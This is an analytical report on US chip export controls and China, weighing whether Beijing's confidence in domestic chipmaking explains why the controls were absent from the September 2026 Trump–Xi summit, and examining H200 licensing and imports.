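# Did Chinese chip self-reliance keep US export controls off the agenda at the September 2026 Trump–Xi summit?

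## The September 2026 summit and the chip controls it left alone

On 24 September 2026 Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House, on the main day of a three-day state visit. It was Xi's first trip to Washington in more than a decade and their second meeting of the year, after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Analysts quoted that day in The Korea Times' *Trump-Xi summit begins with great fanfare but low expectations* (2026) thought the only tangible results might be a longer trade truce and an agreement to examine the threats from artificial intelligence (AI). They were nearly right, though the governments added tariff cuts on a limited set of goods. Neither government announced any change to the US rules that keep the most advanced chips and the machines for making them out of China. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, was nevertheless on the guest list for the state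 dinner.

One explanation, which analysts gave in the Korea Times, is that Beijing has grown more confident in its domestic chip capacity and so pressed less for relief from the controls. This self-reliance explanation makes claims about Chinese factories, what Chinese leaders believe, and how they bargained.

### What the two governments announced

In autumn 2025, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed a truce in a trade war in which mutual tariffs had topped 100 per cent. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China agreed to halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets and many other products), and stop retaliating against American semiconductor companies. At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing, Heidi Crebo-Rediker said the Chinese licensing regime that the truce paused was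 built much like the American one and reached well beyond China's borders. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but on the eve of the summit the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, extended it to 10 January 2027.

The proposed tariff cuts cover about 30 billion dollars of goods in each direction. According to the White House wording quoted in The Korea Herald's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts* (2026), the two countries had agreed only on "recommendations for more favorable tariff treatment". Open Magazine's *US, China Agree on Tariff Recommendations for $60 Billion in Goods* (2026) noted that Washington gave neither new rates nor a starting date, and IANS's *US-China tariff plan covers $30 billion each way* (2026) reported two days later that the lower tariffs had still not taken effect. The cuts would apply to American farm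 products, fish, timber, cosmetics and medical devices, and to Chinese small appliances, toys, holiday decorations and children's car seats. Rhodium Group's *All Fun and Games?* (2026) called them the summit's most concrete outcome and estimated that they could raise annual US goods exports by 10.3 billion dollars and Chinese goods exports by 11 billion. Both governments limited the cuts to "non-sensitive" goods, so advanced chips were very unlikely to be included.

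The two sides agreed to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, but neither commitment concerns hardware.

The Chinese government's own list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes Iran's nuclear programme and two pandas for Zoo Atlanta but has no entry on chips. The closest item is an extension of what negotiators had achieved in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, in talks that Fortune (2025) described as covering tariffs, shipping fees, fentanyl and export controls. In a briefing reported in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked Washington to treat Chinese companies fairly and said that the two countries should not "guard against each other" on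 AI. These remarks could be taken as a complaint about chip controls, but Wang did not name any.

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) as the visit ended. The Associated Press account of it in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), mentions Chinese purchases of American coal and continued work on rare-earth shortages, but again no change to chip rules. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition and Taiwan among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

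Outcome lists like this are a poor guide to what the negotiators discussed, because governments publish what they agreed on. A demand that one side pressed for hours and the other refused would be missing from the list, just as if nobody had made it.

### The controls in force that day

In this report, "export controls" means US rules that require a licence to send listed chips, chipmaking tools or software to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the rules in all four layers described below. It often refuses licences, and it reviews applications for some goods under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it will probably refuse them. Its Entity List names companies and institutions that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. Its foreign-produced direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad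 with American technology, so US law can apply to a factory in a third country.

#### Finished AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend family is the main Chinese alternative. Governments care about these chips because together they make up a country's compute, its total processing power for AI.

BIS brought Nvidia's A100 and H100 under export control in October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts how Nvidia then redesigned its chips to fit the rules and how BIS responded. Nvidia first slowed the connection between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. In 2023 BIS brought these models under control by adding total processing performance (roughly, speed multiplied by the length of the numbers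 a chip works on) and performance density (that figure relative to the chip's area) to its criteria. Nvidia then produced the H20, with fewer processing cores but fast memory. BIS required a licence for the H20 in 2025, and in August of that year approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

By the time of the summit, the US had loosened its limits on chip sales to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, again in return for a payment to the government. The H200 is an older-generation chip but still the company's second best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into practice from 15 January 2026. Under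 this rule, officials judge an application case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer as a result, ship no more than half as much to China as to US customers, and have an independent American laboratory test the goods. Faster chips still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China.

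Five days before the summit, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not being delivered.

#### Chipmaking tools

Factories make chips by using light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon disc called a wafer, a step known as lithography. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print finer patterns. A factory that has only DUV machines can get partway to EUV results by printing one layer in several passes, known as multi-patterning. The extra passes take time and create more chances for error, which tends to lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

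Chinese companies cannot buy EUV machines. BIS imposed controls on tools for advanced chips in 2022, and the US government then negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of this equipment, to bring their rules closer to its own. In 2024 BIS extended the controls to tools used for both older and advanced nodes, DUV equipment, and multi-patterning techniques. It also applied the foreign-produced direct product rule to chipmaking tools.

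This layer of controls has gaps because BIS attaches many of the restrictions to particular buyers or uses, so an unlisted company can buy what a listed one cannot. For example, Changxin Memory Technologies, a leader in China's effort to make advanced memory, was still free to buy American tools as of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Two House committee chairmen complained about such gaps in a letter reported in Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools*. According to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), two senators and a representative introduced a bill in April 2026 that would tighten the tool controls and bring Dutch and Japanese rules into line with them.

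#### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips right beside the processor, which reduces the time a fast processor spends waiting for data. BIS put HBM under China-wide controls in 2024, and the wider direct product rule of the same year extended to South Korean firms operating in China.

The controls restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold as a separate component. An H20 or H200 comes with its HBM already fitted, and a licence for the chip covers the memory too. But Huawei cannot legally import the separate HBM stacks it would need for its Ascend chips, and some experts consider this the tightest constraint on Chinese production of AI chips.

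#### Design software

Engineers lay out and check modern chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, much of it American. In 2023 BIS extended its controls to Chinese design firms that use these tools. Observers saw this as an attempt to stop those firms from sending advanced designs to factories outside China, such as those in Taiwan. In May 2025 BIS told the software companies that they needed a licence to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. On the day of the summit, EDA software was the most lightly controlled layer, with restrictions on listed buyers and advanced uses but no general licence requirement.

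The silence on chip controls in September 2026 needs explaining largely because of the earlier exchange of software for magnets. The United States had made a practice of rejecting Chinese attempts to negotiate over security controls, and some former officials objected in 2025 when the administration seemed to abandon that practice. But by then Washington had lifted one chip control in return for a concession on minerals, and Beijing was reportedly pressing for looser rules on HBM too. A year later, minerals were still under negotiation and the HBM controls were still in place, but the summit's results included no trade of one for the other.

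### Three claims in one explanation

Spelled out, the self-reliance explanation is a chain:

1. **Capacity.** China's ability to make AI chips has grown.
2. **Confidence.** Beijing's leaders are more confident because of that growth.
3. **Restraint.** Their confidence made them press less for relief from US controls.

The explanation needs all of them, and any one can fail while the rest hold.

Chinese leaders could have been confident about chip capacity even if output had barely improved. They learn about the industry from ministries and state-backed companies, which have strong incentives to report success. If those reports overstated progress, Beijing could still have held back because it was confident. The diplomatic explanation would then hold, although the confidence claim would need to say that the leaders relied on growth they believed in, and the claim that capacity had grown substantially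 would be wrong.

Even if Huawei is making more and better Ascend chips, and Xi's negotiators held back because they felt strong, their confidence may have come from something else. Rare earths are the obvious candidate, since the White House was still trying in September 2026 to get shipments back to "appropriate levels". A government that can withhold something the other side needs does not have to plead for chips, whatever its own factories can make. If so, the claim that progress in chipmaking made the negotiators confident is wrong.

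Restraint is the easiest of the three to get wrong because it involves two claims, that Beijing pressed less than before and that it did so out of confidence. Washington may have declined to discuss chip controls, as a remark by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026) suggests. Xi may have preferred to spend the meeting on Taiwan, where Reuters had expected a push against American arms sales. Or Chinese officials may have pressed for chip relief in private as hard as ever, without success. Any of these could be true even if China's chips had improved and its leaders were confident.

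The claims about capacity and restraint need different evidence. Tests of Ascend chips, estimates of factory output and the experience of Chinese AI developers all help in assessing capacity. Developers' experience matters because a chip that engineers avoid adds little usable compute. Even good benchmark results can't show what Xi's negotiators asked for. Official statements are mainly useful as evidence about restraint, provided there is a baseline to compare them with, such as the reported pressure over HBM in 2025.

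The best evidence of Beijing's confidence is its conduct, above all whether it takes American chips when it can get them. But that conduct is hard to interpret, because a government will subsidise domestic chips and steer buyers towards them whether it fears being cut off or has stopped worrying about it. In 2014, years before the main controls, China set itself the goal of a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that the controls then sped the effort up.

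## What officials and analysts said about the missing issue

The fullest public case for the self-reliance explanation appeared on 27 September 2026 in the South China Morning Post (SCMP), a Hong Kong newspaper. In South Korea, The Korea Times also runs SCMP articles, including *Nvidia scandal may test fragile US-China truce, experts say* (2026). Two Chinese-language retellings of the September article agree on most of its content. 凤凰网's *芯片问题未随这对表亲上主桌，中国内功更强了* (2026) carries a piece by the nationalist mainland site Guancha, and 彭 (2026) wrote *黃仁勳、蘇姿丰同桌川習！晶片管制卻從成果清單「神隱」* for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk.

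### The case for growing confidence

The SCMP relied on two analysts. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution in Washington, found it odd that chip controls were missing from the summit, because Xi had often raised them with Joe Biden. Chan thought the biggest change since then was Beijing's growing confidence in its own chip effort. The October 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing, but Chinese companies had since made real progress on a domestic supply chain, and Beijing now seemed more relaxed about the existing controls. Paul Triolo, who leads technology policy work at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought Beijing was probably satisfied with what its industry had achieved under the controls.

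The article's numbers come from the market research firm TrendForce, which forecast that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, would take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, while the share of Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers would fall from 34 to 21 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of capacity. Nvidia would lose share in China even if Ascend chips had not improved, because Washington bars its best products and Beijing discourages purchases of the rest. Domestic suppliers can also hold four-fifths of the market while it remains badly short of chips.

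Neither analyst cited a Chinese official who said confidence was the reason for the silence. Chan inferred it because Chinese leaders raised the controls less often over the same years that Chinese chipmaking improved. But Biden also left office in those years, and Beijing learned in 2025 how much it could get by withholding rare earths.

The best evidence in the article is a comparison between two sets of AI talks. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI safety, and former Biden officials recalled that the Chinese side tied progress to the removal of chip controls. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and He Lifeng held AI talks in New York. According to Greer, as 彭 reported, they did not discuss export controls and agreed on the channel for AI incidents. Chinese negotiators could have linked the two subjects, as they had in Geneva, but apparently didn't. This is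 reasonable support for the claim of restraint, although it relies on an American official's account and doesn't establish why the Chinese side would have held back.

Triolo suggested in the same article that the quiet on both sides might instead reflect domestic politics, with powerful Americans pushing for tighter controls and some in China calling for more self-reliance. If so, Xi's negotiators, whatever they thought of Huawei's progress, might avoid asking for American chips because people at home would object.

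Analysts had read the previous summit in much the same way. On 15 May 2026, as Trump's visit to Beijing ended, the research firm Trivium China concluded in *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) that easing the controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing. Five days later, MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the silence "in part" to Beijing's "reduced urgency" as it sped up its push for self-sufficiency. The silence in September is consistent with this view, but also with the view that Washington had closed the subject.

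Trivium China argued that Beijing wants its companies to use domestic technology "even if those alternatives remain inferior for now", and that American controls help by pushing them towards it. A government that thinks this way has a reason not to ask for relief even when its chips are poor. It may have more reason then, since customers would abandon a poor domestic chip as soon as they could buy a better one. Chan's explanation depends on confidence, so proof that Ascend chips are bad or scarce would weaken it but barely affect Trivium's.

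A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from the Stanford forum DigiChina, left open whether China's chip industry had developed enough for leaders to feel that H200 imports would no longer hold it back, or whether the shortage of compute had become so severe that they would accept the imports anyway.

### What Greer and Lutnick said

American officials are the main source for the claim that nobody discussed the controls. After the May summit, Greer told Bloomberg TV, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." But he also called them "not a major topic" in the same interview, as quoted in The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*, which would allow for some discussion of them. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai includes a conflicting remark that the issue "did come up" and that "something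 could happen on that". The account attributes the mixed messages to American ambivalence, since companies want to sell China their second-tier chips while officials worry that Chinese firms will use them to narrow the gap. Reuters reported that the administration cleared H200 sales to several Chinese companies after the meeting.

Greer spoke again on 25 September, to CNBC. According to 凤凰网, he said that the two sides had not discussed export controls during that round of trade negotiations. According to 彭, he said that all export controls "involving national security" were outside the negotiations. If the subject never came up, Beijing may not have cared enough to raise it. If it was excluded, that was more likely Washington's decision, since Washington has usually refused to bargain over security controls. Neither version covers everything Trump and Xi said to each other.

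*미·중 정상회담서 '반도체 규제 완화' 빠질 듯⋯AI는 논의* (정, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC on 2 September, three weeks before the summit, that looser export controls would not be a main topic. Lutnick said Trump had offered to sell China some chips as a goodwill gesture, but China raised various concerns and did not buy them. He saw no further need for the offer because it could not achieve its purpose. In April, Lutnick had told Congress that China had not bought any H200s because it wanted to direct investment into its own industry.

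Lutnick's department administers the controls, so he was well placed to know, and his account gives the self-reliance explanation some support. A government desperate for American chips does not usually turn them down. However, Asia Times reported at one point that Beijing had decided to let companies import 200,000 H200s, so the refusal was less complete than Lutnick made it sound. The offer also covered an older AI chip, and Lutnick did not mention chipmaking tools or separate HBM, so Beijing could have rejected the H200 and still badly wanted the tools.

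Both governments also have reasons to like this explanation. It lets Lutnick present Trump as generous and spares the administration from saying that it refused to negotiate. Guancha told its Chinese readers in a headline that the country's inner strength had grown. Because the explanation suits both governments, it would spread even if it were false, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is true.

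### Whether Beijing stopped asking

*Trump, Xi head into Washington summit* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times on the day of the summit, listed looser restrictions on advanced chips among the things Xi wanted, along with an end to American arms sales to Taiwan. This contradicts the idea that Xi had lost interest, though the AP did not attribute it to a named official and may have been describing China's long-standing position. A Reuters report in The Korea Times listed "technology" among the subjects the two leaders discussed, which may or may not have included chips.

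Chinese ministries continued to complain about US chip restrictions. In the days before the May summit, the Commerce Ministry publicly attacked the MATCH Act, an April bill to tighten controls on chipmaking tools. According to 凤凰网, the bill would also stop Japanese and Dutch companies from servicing machines already in China. By September, senators had added it to their version of the annual defence bill, which improved its chances of becoming law. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, had also accused Washington of politicising trade and technology and of coercing other countries into suppressing China's chip industry.

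The MATCH Act would add new restrictions, and Chinese officials seem to have treated new restrictions very differently from old ones. Triolo told the SCMP that these officials would regard any further control as a breach of the Busan truce and would respond by widening their own controls on rare earths and the equipment for producing them. This fits what happened in November, when the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after Washington tightened its chip rules again. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls" and that doing so was "very important for China".

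The evidence fits a government that had largely stopped asking American negotiators to remove existing controls but was still fighting hard against new ones. That opposition limits how much confidence in self-reliance we can attribute to Chinese leaders. If they believed their factories no longer needed foreign help, they would have little reason to attack a bill about foreign tools and repairs. They could well believe that China can live with the present controls and still fear losing the equipment and servicing it gets today.

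### Busan, Beijing and Washington compared

Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, Beijing in May 2026 and Washington in September. The Busan meeting is the most informative because Trump talked about chips before and after it. The day before the meeting, Trump planned to discuss selling China the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation that is more powerful than the H20, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025). White House officials and members of Congress objected. Trump then did not raise Blackwell with Xi, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). But he told reporters that they had discussed "taking chips", with the United States as a "referee" between Nvidia and Chinese regulators, according to *Trump Says the US Will ‘Referee’ Nvidia’s Chip Talks with China*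 (Alleyne, 2025). Xinhua's account of the meeting did not mention chips.

| Meeting | Signs that chips came up | Signs that they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | Trump described a discussion about China "taking chips" | Trump did not raise Blackwell; Xinhua did not mention chips |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The remark recorded by Fudan University that the issue "did come up" | Greer said that the meeting did not cover chip export controls |
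| Washington, September 2026 | The AP expected Xi to seek looser controls; Reuters listed "technology" as a topic | Greer said that the trade and AI talks left controls out; neither government's list of outcomes has an entry on them |

In these accounts, Trump is the only leader on record as discussing chips, and none of them describes Xi asking for relief at any of the meetings. But other evidence suggests that Beijing was seeking relief in 2025, which counts against a steady Chinese policy of not asking. Beijing was reportedly pressing that year for looser rules on HBM. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, writing while the two governments were negotiating over the sale of TikTok, was sure that Beijing was putting "heavy pressure on Washington" to loosen technology controls further, but was inferring this rather than reporting what any negotiator had asked for. If the inference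 was even roughly right, Xinhua left chips out of its account of the Busan meeting soon after a period of heavy Chinese pressure, and after a conversation in which, by Trump's account, chips came up.

This is why silence in an official account (a readout, in diplomatic language) is such weak evidence of motive. How far it should move anyone depends on how much likelier the silence is under one explanation than under another:

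$$\frac{P(\text{confident}\mid\text{silence})}{P(\text{still pressing}\mid\text{silence})}=\frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{still pressing})}\times\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{confident})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{still pressing})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a confident Beijing would always leave chips out of a readout, and that a Beijing still pressing for relief would leave them out 80 per cent of the time. The omission would then be 1.25 times as likely if Beijing was confident. Someone who started out 50 per cent sure that Beijing was confident would end up only about 56 per cent sure.

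Chinese officials have good reasons to omit a failed request from their readouts. Publishing it would show that Xi asked Trump for a favour and did not get it, and would reveal to American negotiators how much China still needs US technology. Greer's statements are better evidence than the readouts because he described the talks themselves. But even a complete transcript with no mention of chips would not explain why Beijing did not raise them.

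### Other explanations for the silence

#### Washington would not bargain

Greer and Lutnick come closest to saying that Washington kept export controls off the agenda. Greer described security controls as outside the talks, and three weeks before the summit Lutnick ruled out looser controls as a main topic. Negotiators rarely spend a summit on a request that the other side has already refused in public. If that is why the issue was missing, Beijing still wants relief and would ask for it as soon as Washington showed any willingness to discuss it. Beijing's response would be lukewarm if self-reliance were the reason.

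The H200 offer was an opening of this kind, and Lutnick's account of the Chinese response supports the self-reliance explanation, at least for finished chips. Washington has not offered chipmaking tools or HBM, so there is no comparable test for them. Beijing is also unlikely to have thought that US export controls were completely non-negotiable, since Washington had lifted its software restrictions in exchange for magnets the year before.

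#### Rare earths had already restrained Washington

China's hold on rare earths may have protected Beijing well enough from new controls that it did not need to ask for anything. The history of the truce makes this plausible. During 2025, American tariffs on Chinese goods peaked at 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods at 125 per cent, while the two governments also fought over technology. According to Digital Today's summary of his report, Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics described an unprecedented escalation in which Washington extended its controls to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies and imposed, then withdrew, the software restrictions.

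Beijing's rare-earth rules that autumn threatened penalties over even trace amounts of the metals. According to Daum's *Tentative U.S.-China rare earths deal allows manufacturers, markets to breathe sigh of relief*, they also contributed to delivery delays at ASML, the Dutch company that is the only supplier of EUV chipmaking machines. At Busan, Beijing suspended the rules for a year. Average American tariffs then fell to roughly 47 per cent and Chinese tariffs to the mid-30s, and both sides paused some of their export controls. When Bessent and He extended the truce in September 2026, they also extended that pause. In this limited sense the summit did deal with export controls, although no one described it that way.

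A former official from the first Trump and Biden administrations told The Wire China that export controls were not "in vogue" and that the administration would do little about them until it had settled most of what Trump wanted on trade. If that was still true in 2026, the rare-earth explanation predicts few new American controls during the truce and a sharp Chinese reaction to any that appeared, while the self-reliance explanation predicts neither.

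The Chinese reaction fits the prediction well, but American restraint was inconsistent. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that exporters needed a licence to send advanced processors to the overseas units of companies headquartered in China. On 16 November, as Trump set off for Asia, the administration required companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain licences for advanced chips because it saw a higher risk that the chips would benefit China. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so it did not come from a few export officials defying the administration. Chinese leverage may still have kept Washington from doing more.

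If rare earths gave Beijing so much power, it is unclear why it didn't demand more. Cho Yeon-joo, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities in Seoul, suggested before the May summit that China could use them to win looser chip controls, according to Bloomingbit's *Will Trump-Xi Ease Chip Curbs?*. Bown has proposed that the two countries negotiate a gradual, joint reduction of their dominance over chips and critical minerals. Neither summit produced either outcome. Under the self-reliance explanation, this was because Beijing wanted the chips less than it wanted other things. But Beijing may also have thought it had already used all its leverage to hold off tariffs and new controls.

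#### Both sides were protecting the truce

Ryan Hass, who advised Barack Obama on China, told the AP before the summit that both governments would aim for "small gains and conflict avoidance". In *Why the Trump-Xi summit in Washington could be considered a win for Beijing*, Kok and Lim (2026) argued that avoiding contentious issues favoured China. Xi told Trump that the two countries should shorten their list of problems, according to Xinhua's account in The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). South Korean memory-chip makers, who sell and manufacture in China, saw the result as a postponement. They were relieved that the conflict had not grown but still unsure about their Chinese business, according to 이데일리's *미중 회담서 빠진 반도체 합의…K메모리 '안도 반 긴장 반'* (2026).

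Xi urged Trump to oppose Taiwan's independence, so Beijing was willing to raise at least one subject that could spoil the mood. Wanting to keep the summit friendly therefore doesn't by itself explain why Xi made no request about chips. Perhaps he cared more about Taiwan, expected no movement on chips, or felt less need for them.

The truce explanation fits later events better, because it predicts that Beijing would hold back even when provoked. After the November rule, Beijing extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, three metals used in electronics. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) linked this restraint to Xi's wish for stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. Confidence in domestic chips would not by itself predict such restraint, since a government that needed American technology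 less could retaliate more freely.

#### Each side thought time was on its side

Edgard Kagan, who handled East Asia policy at the State Department under Trump and Biden, told the AP that Trump expected the American economy and AI industry to pull ahead while the country found other sources of rare earths. Kagan thought Xi believed the United States was in "hurtling decline". Leaders with these beliefs would both see an early settlement as a bad deal and prefer to extend the truce rather than resolve the underlying disputes.

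The negotiations over extending the truce give more reason to think that Xi expected to gain strength by waiting than that Trump did. Beijing had indicated that it wanted the truce to last until Trump's term ends in January 2029, which would make sense if it expected to be stronger by then. American officials suggested three to six months because China had been slow to deliver rare earths and to buy soybeans and aircraft, and the two sides settled on two months. The short American offers suggest that officials wanted to keep pressure on China, whatever Trump thought about the long run.

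Kagan's account overlaps with the self-reliance explanation, since a steadily improving chip industry would give Xi a good reason to wait. The two differ on why he is patient. If it is because he thinks America is declining, he should also be patient about tariffs and Taiwan, and a bad year for Huawei's factories would hardly matter. Such a year should lead his negotiators to ask for relief again if his patience depends on Chinese chips.

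## How Beijing acted on American chips before and after the summit

Throughout 2026, Chinese officials had to decide whether to let in the H200s that Trump had agreed to sell. Those decisions are better evidence of what Beijing wanted than the summit agenda is. Officials could leave chips off the agenda without giving anything up, but every H200 they kept out was one that a company such as ByteDance or Alibaba wanted to use. In November, Washington restricted the rented computing power in other countries that Chinese companies had been using freely, and Beijing had to show how strongly it objected.

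### The H200 from approval to stockpile

When Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, he reserved 25 per cent of each sale for the US government. TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan. To collect the government's share, the United States requires the chips to enter the country and incur a 25 per cent tariff before they go on to China, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The detour is probably necessary because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also suits the January licensing rule, which requires an American laboratory to test the chips.

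Reuters attributed the approval to trade negotiations and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. Because Huang, a well-connected American, was making the case for finished chips, Beijing's negotiators had less reason to make it themselves.

By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to Financial Times reporting from August 2026 summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, so the licences covered at most about a million. But China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), insisted on approving every purchase case by case, and for months it approved almost none. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.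 In mid-July an American trade official told a congressional hearing that only a very small quantity of the licensed chips had shipped.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told DigiChina in May that officials in Beijing had deliberately delayed earlier purchases while they argued over whether American chips would deepen China's dependence. She described "security hawks", who would accept Nvidia's chips only as a stopgap, and "development boosters", who put more weight on what Chinese AI companies needed. To see which camp had more influence, Lee suggested watching how many chips arrived and what companies used them for.

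By that measure the boosters gained some ground over the summer. In July the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to turn to Chinese processors first for inference (running trained models). By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s, the first meaningful deliveries to mainland China since Trump's approval.

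Those 20,000 chips were the only sizeable deliveries reported by the time of the summit. Stan reported five days before the summit that the licensed chips were not being delivered, and Lutnick said that China had not bought them. Both statements were slightly too strong, though 20,000 is only 2 per cent of a million.

Beijing did not want most of the remaining chips on the mainland. Regulators steered buyers towards keeping most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which, according to Tom's Hardware, cannot supply the electricity to run them. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there by early November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already arrived. By then, several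 large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small quantities had also come in through intermediaries.

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check on these numbers. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November, said on the 17th that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far too little for a processor of this kind, so Nvidia can't have booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sold. At an assumed price of $30,000, the revenue would cover about 80,000 chips.

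Kress also said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

Chinese companies wanted to buy far more American chips than Beijing allowed. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over 35 billion dollars. But the officials who held up the H200 could also hold up delivery of these cards.

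### Confidence, protection or suspicion

Officials might turn away American chips whether they trust or doubt Chinese ones, so the refusals alone don't show which view led to the decision. The details of what Beijing blocked and what it let through offer some evidence.

| Possible motive | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in domestic chips | Little need to block imports, because buyers would choose Chinese chips anyway; weak demand for Nvidia servers | The NDRC held back purchases that companies wanted; H200 server prices tripled |
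| Protection of an industry that is still behind | Tight limits where Chinese chips can compete and exemptions where they can't | Officials allowed some H200s for training and favoured Chinese chips for inference |
| Suspicion of dependence or tampering | A cap on American chips, and distance from them, however good the Chinese ones are | Companies received about 10,000 chips each; regulators wanted most of the rest in Hong Kong |

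Confidence in the current quality and supply of Chinese chips is the explanation that fits the record worst. If Huawei could already supply enough chips as good as the H200, the NDRC would have had very little to block, and nobody would pay triple for an Nvidia server.

Confidence about the future is harder to rule out. Officials who expect Huawei to catch up within a few years could accept a shortage now so that it has customers in the meantime. This is almost the same policy as protection, and the two motives would lead to different policies only as Chinese chips improved. Confident officials could then relax the approvals because Huawei would no longer need the help, while officials set on protection would end the exemption for training as soon as a Chinese company had a decent training chip to sell.

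A wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains the July guidance well. Reuters describes the H200 as useful for training because it has capabilities that Chinese alternatives do not yet match, particularly in combination with Nvidia's software. Officials let some chips through for the job that Chinese suppliers do worst and reserved the easier job for those suppliers. Officials worried mainly about dependence on Nvidia might well have been strictest about training instead, because engineers who train models on its chips also build their work around its software.

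Beijing still has good reason to fear dependence on American chips, because the supply has been erratic. Washington required a licence for the H20 in 2025, then approved sales within months. It approved the H200 that December, but by the following November Nvidia had stopped shipping it. A company that planned around the H200 would have had less than a year of reliable permission from Washington. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told DigiChina that the chips also tie Chinese AI to Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. He argued that Beijing can excuse reliance on Nvidia as a temporary necessity, but that reliance on Taiwan is harder to accept.

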